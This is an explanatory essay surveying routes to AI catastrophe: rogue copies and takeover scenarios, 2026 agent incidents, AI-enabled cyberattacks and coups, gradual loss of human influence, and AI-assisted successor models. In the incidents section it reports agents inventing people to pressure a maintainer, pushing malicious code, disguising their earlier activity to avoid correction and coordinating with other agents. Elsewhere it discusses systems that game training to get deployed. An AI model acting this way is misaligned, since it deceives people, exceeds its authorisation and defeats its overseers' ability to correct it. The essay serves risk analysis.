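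He also considers a world that runs very few human-level AIs out of caution, and thinks it might be even more dangerous. A single copy that got free would face little competition for computing power and could multiply. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". This is plausible if the only precaution is to run few AIs. But a world that cautious might also closely monitor who was using large numbers of chips.

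An AI might not need to escape. Sotala lists reasons why its owners might release it voluntarily: profit or competition, criminal purposes, ethical conviction, confidence that it is safe, or desperation. It could also be in control in practice while still confined. In one of his scenarios, Google grows more powerful by following an AI adviser's suggestions on strategy, and takes increasingly questionable actions until nobody can stop it. Sotala also imagines employees who won't risk their jobs by going against an adviser that has never been wrong.

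### People would have AI too

Defenders can run many copies too. If a model escapes, its developer still has the model and the chips that trained it, and could probably run far more copies than the escaped model could. Other companies and governments would have their own AI systems.

Karnofsky replies that this balance of power doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to work together, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs relative to that of people. He is right if his premise holds, but the objection is that it may not. If only some AIs are misaligned, the total number of AIs is a poor guide to who would win.

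In *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (2017), LessWrong contributor Alex Mennen concedes that AIs that haven't gone through an explosion would surpass humans by a smaller margin, so they would probably have a less decisive advantage and be more likely to fail. It would also be more reasonable to hope to contain them than to contain a system that had already gone through one. Their power would grow more slowly too, so several AIs might each become able to overpower humanity without being able to overpower one another. Mennen added this last point after it was raised by a commenter, who also suggested that people working with AI, perhaps through brain–computer interfaces, might keep up with purely artificial competitors for a significant period.

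Competition between AIs could make other dangers worse. Sotala describes two AIs that could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so both have a reason to act early, even if their chances of success are slim. In his scenario "The wars of the desperate AIs", many weak and misaligned systems attack for this reason, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. He distinguishes a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million deaths or more, from the decisive advantage needed for world domination. Millions of people might therefore die even if well-equipped defenders defeat every attempted takeover.

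### Dependence on human labour

Chips break down, and the power stations, mines and factories needed to run and replace them depend on human workers. AIs that killed or disabled everyone in 2026 would soon lose their electricity. AIs would therefore have to keep people working for them, through payment, deception or threats, or wait until robots could do the work.

Sotala acknowledges a related limit on machines that design faster machines. They can speed up only to the extent that they can make hardware without human help, so rapid progress would require largely automated factories. He suggests that people may already have automated them by the time such an AI exists. A takeover may also depend on this kind of automation, and if so, the danger would increase with progress in robotics even if AI models did not improve.

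An AI that relies on people has to keep them working, which takes time and gives them chances to notice and resist. This protects only against AIs that understand their dependence and care about what happens later. An AI that misjudged how much it relied on people, or whose goal didn't require its own survival, could still cause a catastrophe that it could not survive.

### Takeover before self-improvement

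Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that combines most of these elements. A fictional company trains an AI called Sable, which ends up with aims its developers didn't intend. Some copies of Sable work for businesses, while others escape the company's control and acquire money and hardware. Sable could try to build a smarter AI, but it holds back because it can't yet be sure the new system would share its aims. It causes a pandemic, and the survivors hand over more and more chips and robots to AI as they struggle to cope.

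The story shows how an AI might deal with its dependence on humans, by leaving enough of them alive to build their replacement, but it isn't evidence that any of this would happen. It also relies on the assumption that an AI could gain the upper hand over humanity before it could safely build a better version of itself.

Mennen examined that assumption in 2017. An intelligence explosion starts when AIs become sufficiently better than human researchers at creating AI, and a takeover becomes possible when they become sufficiently better than humanity at getting what they want in the world. Mennen gave two reasons why takeover might come first. AIs were bad at programming AI at the time, so it might turn out to be especially hard for them. And an AI that couldn't pass its own preferences on to a successor might choose not to build one.

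His first reason is less convincing now that AI models write most of the code at some of the companies that make them. The second is stronger. It is much the same reluctance that Salib describes, and it is why Sable holds back. It applies best to systems like today's models, which have no explicit description of their own preferences that they could copy into a successor. But it concerns only what an AI would choose to do, and its developers could build the successor anyway.

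### Agent incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents did on a small scale some of what a takeover by copies would involve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve a computer-security challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately left them connected to the internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

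One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents and explaining how to use accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used the accounts. So separately run agents can find and help each other without anyone arranging it. But these agents all had the same challenge to solve, so their cooperation is weak evidence that copies with different jobs would unite against people. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent made a small attempt to avoid correction by editing its earlier activity to look harmless, and it considered taking on a new identity so that it could continue. No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems, and AISI shut down every run within an hour of the first alert.

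AISI believes the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to think there was no legitimate solution, but it behaved the same way in some runs with sound instructions. It is less clear whether the agent knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the test in simulation. They found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

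Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The same weights behaved acceptably in the other 34, so copies of a system don't always fail alike. A tendency that appears in one run in five could do a lot of damage across a million copies, but a coordinated takeover would require the copies to behave much more consistently.

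The rate was far lower elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, in most of which the model had no such opportunity, and found no other case as serious. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) lists a critic's complaint that the company told Congress such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then later retreated from that claim.

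OpenAI has reported incidents too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). AISI takes the incidents at both companies, and its own, as a sign that the danger no longer comes only from people who misuse public models. Capable agents used in internal research may also do harm by going beyond what anyone authorised.

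Nothing in AISI's account suggests that the agents in its test sought power beyond what they thought the task required. But Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on an AI valuing power for its own sake. An agent that deceives a stranger or covers its tracks to finish a job is already seeking a little unauthorised power.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI starting a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's permission. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026*, METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very robust. A takeover by copies would need rogue deployments robust enough to survive for months while people tried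 to shut them down.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* distinguishes context-dependent misalignment from pervasive misalignment. Karnofsky's scenario requires something close to the pervasive kind, since most copies have to be on the same side. Anthropic considers severe, undetected misalignment of that kind very unlikely in its models. But it is less confident that its defences would work if that judgement is wrong, and calls catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

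In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

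Cotra, whose forecast Karnofsky used, explains that nobody can yet offer a firmer judgement because there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. She also reports that after the year's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training to improve safety.

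If METR is right about the reason, running many copies has not yet made up for what each copy lacks, even though companies already run enormous numbers of them. More chips would allow more copies but might not remove that limit. A more capable successor might remove it, and the same chips could then run many copies of that model from the day its training ended.

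## Misuse, seizure of power by a few people, and gradual loss of human influence

AI could lead to a catastrophe even if it does what its users ask. This differs from a takeover by copies, in which AI systems turn against the people who run them. A user might want to kill or rule large numbers of people. And if enough users with ordinary aims hand over enough of their work to AI, people in general may lose their influence without anyone planning it.

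### Expert help for attackers

Few people want to cause mass harm, and most of them lack the skill, which a capable model could supply. Unlike in Carlsmith's argument, a person does the planning, so the model needs no aims of its own and has to be expert in only one dangerous field. The attacker also needs access to the model, which could come from a failure of its safeguards or from someone stealing or publishing its weights.

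The best evidence comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in their own software. Anthropic reported that they found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and that several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

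Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. People, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were in fact high or critical, so more than a third were either false alarms or less serious than rated. If the rest of the 6,202 are similar, the model found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities in this code. Anthropic published no such breakdown for the partners' ten thousand.

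Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and by late May they had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and the usual deadline is 90 days. But most maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Even after a patch exists, an attacker with a similar model can exploit the flaw until users install it. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a later Anthropic announcement, still described verifying, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck.

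In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the low number of patches weird and the data "fishy". He complained that Anthropic asked people to trust it without details, and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold details, since a list of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but outsiders can't check most of the total. Some evidence comes from other organisations. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, and AISI reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. If Schneier is right that other models are just as good, misuse is a bigger danger, because more people can get hold of them.

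In May, Anthropic was withholding the model from the public. It said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and that many companies would soon have them. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). OpenAI then said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

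None of this requires a model that improves itself. If models stopped improving, defenders would gain something, because they could fix the flaws that the best model can find without a stronger one finding more. Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities were over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier, though it may also have searched harder. But a fixed model gets cheaper every year, so more attackers can afford it, and programmers keep writing new code with new flaws. Whether defenders would eventually win depends on how quickly they patch, and the results from Glasswing's first weeks aren't encouraging.

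### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. A flaw in a cryptographic algorithm is harder to fix than a bug in one product, because the algorithm has to be replaced in everything that uses it, including devices that nobody maintains.

In July 2026, researchers using Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both as substantial advances that did not affect any system in use.

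On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They also brought forward their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

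Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, concluded that a collapse of cryptography is not imminent. That is reasonable, although the public can't check it while the methods remain secret. The hurry to change systems suggests that the companies expect the weaknesses to matter soon. They pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research, and nothing prevents another laboratory's model from finding an existing weakness.

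The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old algorithms. He made an exception for the case in which AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on, which would leave no safe algorithms to switch to.

### Biology

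Biological misuse has the same structure but is likely to fail at different points. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. The scenario is not evidence that anyone could do this. The research she cites in support concerns the design of toxic compounds. To turn a design into a weapon, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and getting them would give the authorities a chance to notice.

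A successful biological attack would be much harder to remedy than a software flaw. A pathogen spreads without further help from the attacker, and the closest equivalent of a patch is a vaccine that people must develop, test, manufacture and give to billions. AI might speed up development, but it would speed up testing less because, as Anthropic notes, even an AI that builds its own successors can't learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting.

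Misuse could plausibly kill ten million people or more, which Sotala counts as a global catastrophe. Killing everyone or permanently ending civilisation would be much harder, and very few attackers want to do either.

### Coups without accomplices

A person who wants to seize a country usually needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep working, and the public to put up with the result. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempting a coup planned an assault on the Russian parliament, but their commandos refused to carry it out, and the coup failed after three days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can question or refuse orders.

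Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* (2025) that AI could do the work of the people a coup now depends on, so that a tiny group or even one person could stage one in an established democracy. The paper describes three routes. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are personally loyal to them. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that pass every security test, then use them for a coup after the armed forces have deployed them. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its superhuman skill at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power until they can stage a coup. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discusses the paper in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode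 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk.

A president could seize power by replacing soldiers and officials with AI, without a lead over other AI developers. The president already commands the army, so the AI only has to be good enough at the soldiers' jobs, even if every other government has AI just as good. Some people could also stay in their jobs. If automated surveillance and weapons let 1,000 loyalists do the work of 100,000 soldiers, the president has to find only 1,000 people who will go along. This route would probably take years of public procurement, so legislators and officers would have time to object. It would also require robots for whatever soldiers do in person.

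A secret loyalty doesn't need a capability lead either, though a lead would help because armies want the best systems. It needs a trusted supplier and tests that miss the loyalty. A fixed model could keep the loyalty for years. If the company also used that model to help train its successors, the loyalty might pass to them, which would give the plotters more time. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a plot would have to corrupt more than one company.

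Exclusive access requires a large lead, because a rival that has equally capable AI within a few weeks can probably detect the plot or match the weapons. Self-improvement matters most on this route, since it could make a short lead decisive. The cryptographic weaknesses of December are a mild example of exclusive access. For a time, two companies and the US government knew something about internet security that the public did not. The example also suggests that such access may be hard to keep, because two competing companies made discoveries of this kind separately at about the same time.

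Unlike a takeover by copies, where the danger is AI that disobeys, a coup requires AI that follows the plotter's orders. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the paper, joked that alignment would seem to be working if AIs took over a country on someone's orders and handed that person the power. The commenter also thought that such a plotter would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter has to trust the AI with the means to seize power and can't easily use people to control it.

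One remedy is to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to set and enforce such rules. But a model that sees only one task, such as drafting an order to move troops, may be unable to tell a coup from routine work.

A regime that came to power this way might last much longer than earlier dictatorships, which often ended when the army changed sides or the public rose up. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put any pressure on the government. Anthropic also lists mass surveillance and individually tailored manipulation among the possible uses of AI in a future where people still direct AI research. These uses may require better models than today's, but they don't require models that improve themselves.

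### Getting what you measure

Humans could lose influence without anyone plotting to take it from them. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes two ways this could happen through the ordinary use of AI.

Christiano's first scenario starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are quick to measure. If an AI system has to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, it can try many messages and keep the ones that work. If it has to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, it can't quickly find out which advice was good. Christiano expects AI to improve at both tasks, but much more at persuasion. If a police force rewards an AI system for reducing reported crime, the system might prevent crimes, or it might discourage people from reporting them.

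People can correct a bad measure once they notice it. Christiano thinks this will work until the systems become too complicated for anyone to follow and the corrections have to come from other AI systems, which people also judge by what they can measure. There may never be a time when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really will be getting richer for a time, and countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily.

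This argument is weaker if AI also makes good advice easier to recognise. For example, Bob could ask several competing models to criticise one another's advice about Alice. Nobody knows whether such methods would still work as manipulation becomes more skilful.

In Christiano's second scenario, AI systems seek influence. Such a system would try to do well in training in order to be deployed, so good results there wouldn't show that it shares its developers' goals. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. If it did, they would be useful and seem harmless for as long as that served them. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then leave society unable to recover from a widespread failure of automated systems, and the influence-seeking systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate. People could also lose control without violence, if generals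 gave an order one day and the machines ignored it.

Some readers took this to describe a scenario in which armies play no part. Carl Shulman objected in a comment on Christiano's essay that such wording is misleading, because the AI systems in these scenarios end up controlling military force that even a united humanity couldn't overcome.

By then it might be too late to go back. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees who do nearly all of the world's work. People could not fire them, because nobody else could do the work and the employees could stop anyone who tried to fire them.

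Christiano thinks rapid progress would make both problems worse, but he says he is scared even if the change takes several years. If progress were fast enough, AI would have less time to spread through society before it became dangerous, and he expects much the same problems would then occur inside a single laboratory. Either version could happen without a system that changes itself, though someone would have to build models much more capable than those of 2019.

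### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues go further than Christiano, because their argument could hold even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. If AI takes over the work, economies, states and cultures will no longer need people to run them, and people's votes and purchases will have less influence.

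The economy shows how people would gradually lose influence. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly use human labour to make things that humans want. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage, and its competitors have to follow. Young people stop training for jobs that AI is about to take, which makes switching to AI even more attractive. As wages shrink, people have less to spend relative to other buyers, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

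People could get richer while this happens. If workers' share of income fell from 60% to 10% while the economy grew tenfold, total wages would rise by two-thirds, but workers' share of spending power would be a sixth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In their simplified model, which draws on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages don't rule out a later collapse.

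States depend on people for taxes as well as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens. In culture, they argue, a harmful ideology has so far needed living believers, which limits how much damage it can do and still survive. An ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves would not have that limit. Their early example, which did little harm, is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, their posts became training data, and later models from other companies could imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

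Kulveit and colleagues argue that government intervention may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will depend on the government instead of employers, and the government will no longer depend on them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) begins its model of gradual loss of control with the same event, AI displacing human labour, and classifies the risk as unintentional. Searching for a dangerous model or a malicious user would therefore not prevent it. The paper instead recommends managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

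The argument depends on AI becoming cheaper than people at nearly all work, including physical work. It also assumes that people who aren't economically useful lose their political power, which is not always true. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments try hard to please them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still depend on workers, most of whom expect to be pensioners one day. There has never been a rich democracy in which hardly anyone works, so neither side has a good precedent.

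### Small harms and sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause a catastrophe. In the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes one overwhelming event. In the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the accumulative process to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

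She uses systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance in one part of a system spreads to others. One failed power station can overload its neighbours and black out a region. Similarly, an error by one AI system could grow as other systems build on it. She focuses on the economy, politics and the military because trouble in any of them affects the other two.

In her thought experiment, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, though the numbers are invented. Fake video and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everybody, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. None of this requires AI that improves itself or is more capable than people in every area.

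The least certain part of Kasirzadeh's scenario is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. A collapse severe enough to end organised society would probably stop most AI systems too, so the survivors might face no AI opponent. In Christiano's scenario, the influence-seeking systems are still there after the crash. Recovery is therefore more likely in Kasirzadeh's scenario, unless people also lose knowledge or resources that they can't replace.

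Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly to both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that in their scenarios feedback only makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas in real societies people organise, strike, vote and fight. Expecting AI to transform society may itself provoke an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before AI can bring about that transformation.

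He is right that history offers many examples of resistance. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and public attitudes, but many countries eventually regulated tobacco and smoking fell sharply. However, the tobacco companies never replaced the voters, officials and doctors who opposed them, as AI might. Resistance also would not necessarily make the future safer. Jedlička expects major social conflict, and governments that fear unrest may be the most eager to automate their police.

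### AI as a normal technology

The main opposing view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had large effects while people remained in control of them. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

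Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces better models, and innovation turns models into products. In diffusion, people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Diffusion is by far the slowest. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they expect it to lag decades behind what the models can do, because institutions and regulators change slowly. In slides for a talk on their essay, Narayanan adds that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether the products are useful.

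If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, gradual loss of influence would be slower than Kulveit and colleagues fear, and people would have many chances to change course. A general who wanted to automate an army would also face decades of institutional delay. Narayanan and Kapoor still discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and they recommend making society resilient enough to withstand failures and attacks it can't prevent. They also take seriously concentrated power, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust, which are much the same harms that Kasirzadeh expects to accumulate.

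Slow diffusion is much less reassuring about misuse, because attackers don't need a regulator's approval or a staff training programme. Hospitals and water companies that take years to adopt AI may also be slow to patch their software, so delay could leave them exposed to attackers who adopt AI at once. Resilience is still good advice. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, stronger login checks and detailed logs because they help even when a patch arrives late.

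Diffusion may also be faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay by the writer Scott Alexander, argued that many professionals were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve.

Anthropic is an extreme case of fast AI adoption. In fifteen months, Claude went from writing a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code to writing most of it. But few organizations are as willing to adopt AI as an AI company, and no regulator had to approve the change. A hospital could easily take ten times as long.

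Kulveit and colleagues never claimed that the process had to be quick, so even a delay of several decades would not answer their argument. The more important disagreement is whether companies that keep people in control will lose to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think they will, because human oversight is slow and expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor think poorly controlled AI is usually bad for business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has a good safety record, has outlasted less careful competitors.

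Both could be right about different industries. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well for harms like car crashes, which everyone can see and which cost the company money within weeks. It works less well when an AI adviser slowly makes its clients more dependent on it, because the clients may never notice and the company earns more. This kind of harm is hard to measure, so neither customers nor regulators are likely to punish it in time.

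## How AI-assisted research produces stronger successors

METR judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment to be low in July 2026, mainly because models weren't capable enough then. That reason holds only until somebody builds a model that is capable enough, and AI systems now do much of the work of building new models. A successor is a new model that an earlier model helped to build. It can be far more capable than the earlier model even if neither ever improves itself.

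### One development cycle

AI companies develop each new model in roughly the same steps: choosing questions, writing code, running experiments, judging the results, training the model, evaluating it and releasing it. AI does much more of the work at some steps than at others. Benchmarks don't show this difference well because they cover the parts of research that are easy to measure. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore breaks the whole job into more than sixty tasks. It rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement.

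Humans still do most of the work of choosing research questions, such as whether a new kind of training data would make a model better at mathematics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers increased their use of AI agents for every type of research work between January and August 2026, but that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

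AI writes much of the code. At Anthropic, an engineer sets the goal and reviews the work, while Claude works out a method and writes the code. An automated Claude reviewer checks the code for bugs and security flaws before it enters the shared codebase.

AI also runs experiments and repairs them when they fail. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time and found the obscure debugging option responsible in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments have seen fewer visitors, and one team has stopped holding office hours. But OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would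 take a person four to eight hours.

Judging results is easier to hand over to AI if people can turn the judgement into a score. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which people couldn't have known from a high score alone.

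In training, people decide which ideas to scale up, but AI directly influences what the new model becomes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that when developers train a model to behave well, another AI usually compares the model's actions with written principles, and the model receives rewards accordingly.

AI also helps to evaluate new models. Anthropic used an automated assessment to measure misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Claude Mythos 5 and found a low level, similar to an earlier model's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check a draft risk report. In a review that took 24 minutes, Mythos 5 called the draft largely faithful, but criticised one section as "more reassuring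 than the full record supports" and noted that some evaluations had leaked into training data. A leaked test may overstate how well a model behaves, because the model may have been trained on it. People still decide what the results mean. Anthropic judged Claude Fable 5.1 to be well below its own researchers and engineers, and METR's outside tests were consistent with that.

People also decide whether to release the model, and to whom. A company can use a model for research before the public sees it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so the next cycle may begin before the release.

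In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. In November, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of the six, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it sets for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

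### How this differs from self-improvement

A successor has its own weights, and the model that helped build it does not change. If the successor turns out badly, the developer can discard it and keep using the old model. Researchers can also compare the two on the same tests.

People and institutions can intervene between one model and the next, or during training. OpenAI did so on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a training service, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it placed further restrictions on Astra because of the model's possible skill at cyberattacks. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. But the allocation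 to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

A model that helps build its successor need not benefit from doing so. Arguments about self-improvement usually assume that an AI has a motive to become more capable, because that would help it achieve whatever goals it has. A model that helps build its successor may have no such motive, and its developer will probably retire it once the successor is ready. The work continues because the developer wants a better product. So even if no AI would ever choose to improve itself, AI could keep improving.

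### Why the successor may still be far more capable

In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, with 50% reliability. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take them about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take them 12 hours. These are the models' 50% time horizons, as measured by METR. They increased 180-fold in two years, and none of the three models changed its own weights.

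That record shows that a company can produce a large gain by replacing one model with another, but not how much the earlier models contributed to the later ones. The developers also had more money, more chips and years of further research, and Pachocki attributes progress in AI mainly to increasing computing power.

Anthropic argues that AI could keep adding to such gains even if it never learns to choose research directions well. Between breakthroughs, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. If people choose the directions and Claude does the rest, each researcher can pursue many more projects. This argument is persuasive as long as fixing and scaling still bring large gains, but much less so if progress comes to depend on a new idea, because AI would then speed up the less important part of the work.

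As Sotala argued, a system with certain crucial capabilities can be dangerous without being better than people at everything. A company that builds a model to do AI research may, even unintentionally, get one that is also very good at breaking into computers.

### Stall, compounding gains or full automation

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic, describe three possible futures.

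Progress might stall because the judgement that makes a great researcher may not come from more data and computing power. Developers would then need a new architecture to replace the transformer. Progress could also stall if chip factories and power grids failed to keep up, or if an outside shock cut the supply of chips or electricity. Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely, because every ability they can measure has so far kept improving. They also point out that a stall would give governments and societies the most time to adapt. The threat models that need only today's systems would remain, but dangers that need a more capable system would be delayed for as long as the stall lasted.

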